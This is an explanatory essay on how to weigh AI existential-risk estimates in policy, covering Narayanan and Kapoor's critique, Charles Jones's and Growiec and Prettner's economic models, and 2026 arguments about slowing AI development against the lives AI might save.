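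Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is political. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think that doing so would probably increase the risk.

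A reader answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that officials should also check that their policies would work well if the risk were high. This seems right. The demand for justification is persuasive against banning a type of model that many people want to use, but much less so against paying for research or inspections, which take little freedom from anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2026 repost, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, that the estimates have become no more rigorous since 2024.

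An official can also calculate the break-even probability, the lowest risk of catastrophe at which a measure is worth taking. A doctoral researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus would start there, because the probability of doom matters only when it affects a choice. If a measure is worth taking at any risk above 0.01 percent, the choice is the same whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent.

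### What economists have calculated

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the value of a statistical life to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). He compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. His calculation ignores future generations.

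Jones then builds a model in which spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best choice in this model is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was low or the spending did little.

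The baseline recommendation looks wrong by the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the value of the lives saved with the cost of one year's spending, although the spending lasts ten years. With the full cost included, the baseline would justify no spending.

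Jones's method can still support large budgets if the risk is higher. Suppose the country spends 10 percent of its output for ten years, or $85,000 a person, and this removes a quarter of the risk, as his baseline assumes.

| Total risk | Risk removed | Value per person | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 points | $25,000 | $85,000 |
| 3.4% | 0.85 points | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| 10% | 2.5 points | $250,000 | $85,000 |

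Smaller programmes give a similar result. With Jones's baseline figures, the first $10 billion would cut the chance of extinction by about one in 800,000. That costs about $25 million for each American life, which is too much, but only about $1 million a life if we count everyone in the world. The result depends most on how much the money reduces the risk, and Jones chose that figure for illustration. Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying that he can't tell us exactly what the right number is. In the abstract of his later chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of output a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

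Other economists ask whether to build the technology at all. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even if advanced AI raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, society should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. The limit is so low because an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, so even that much growth can't make up for more than a small risk of extinction. They also find that someone who accepts the AI scientist Yann LeCun's low estimate of the danger, which they represent as about 1 percent, should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the risk completely, though no actual policy would do that.

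Jones reached a more permissive conclusion in an earlier paper. As *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises it, faster growth is worth the risk only if a given percentage rise in income stays nearly as valuable as people get richer, or if AI greatly lengthens their lives. Longer lives matter so much because the calculation then weighs years of life gained against lives lost. *The AI Dilemma*, a later extension of that model, finds that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if society can pause to work on safety, or if the economy would grow without AI.

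### The 2026 argument about pace

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger gave his estimate in response. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call for slower development and outside evaluators. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that talk of the probability of doom was driving public debate and policy attention more than ever.

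A high probability of catastrophe doesn't by itself determine how fast AI development should go. In the AI Impacts survey where the median estimate was 10 percent, 34 percent of researchers were most optimistic about a faster pace of development over the next five years, 29 percent about the current pace and 34 percent about a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The samples and questions probably differ, so the size of any shift is unclear.

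The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 under slow and rapid progress. The median estimate was 1 percent if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 5 percent if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the four extra percentage points amount to at least 32 million expected deaths.

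This is not an estimate of how many lives a slowdown would save. The slow scenario may be safer partly because the technology turned out to be harder to build, which no policy can bring about. A treaty or a company's pause might also delay the danger without reducing it. If a slowdown achieved a tenth of the difference between the scenarios, it would save at least 3.2 million lives in expectation, but the experts weren't asked how much of it a policy could achieve. The institute's dashboard also collects weekly forecasts from AI models for faster and slower progress.

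Slowing down AI development also means losing lives that AI would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would cut that by 5 percent through better medicine, so that 3 million more people die for each year of delay. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a one-year delay that lowers its risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 8 million lives in expectation, more than the 3 million lost. If the catastrophe would kill only 800 million people, the same delay saves 800,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the 3 million lost. The delay would then have to lower the risk by more than 0.375 percentage points to save more lives than it loses.
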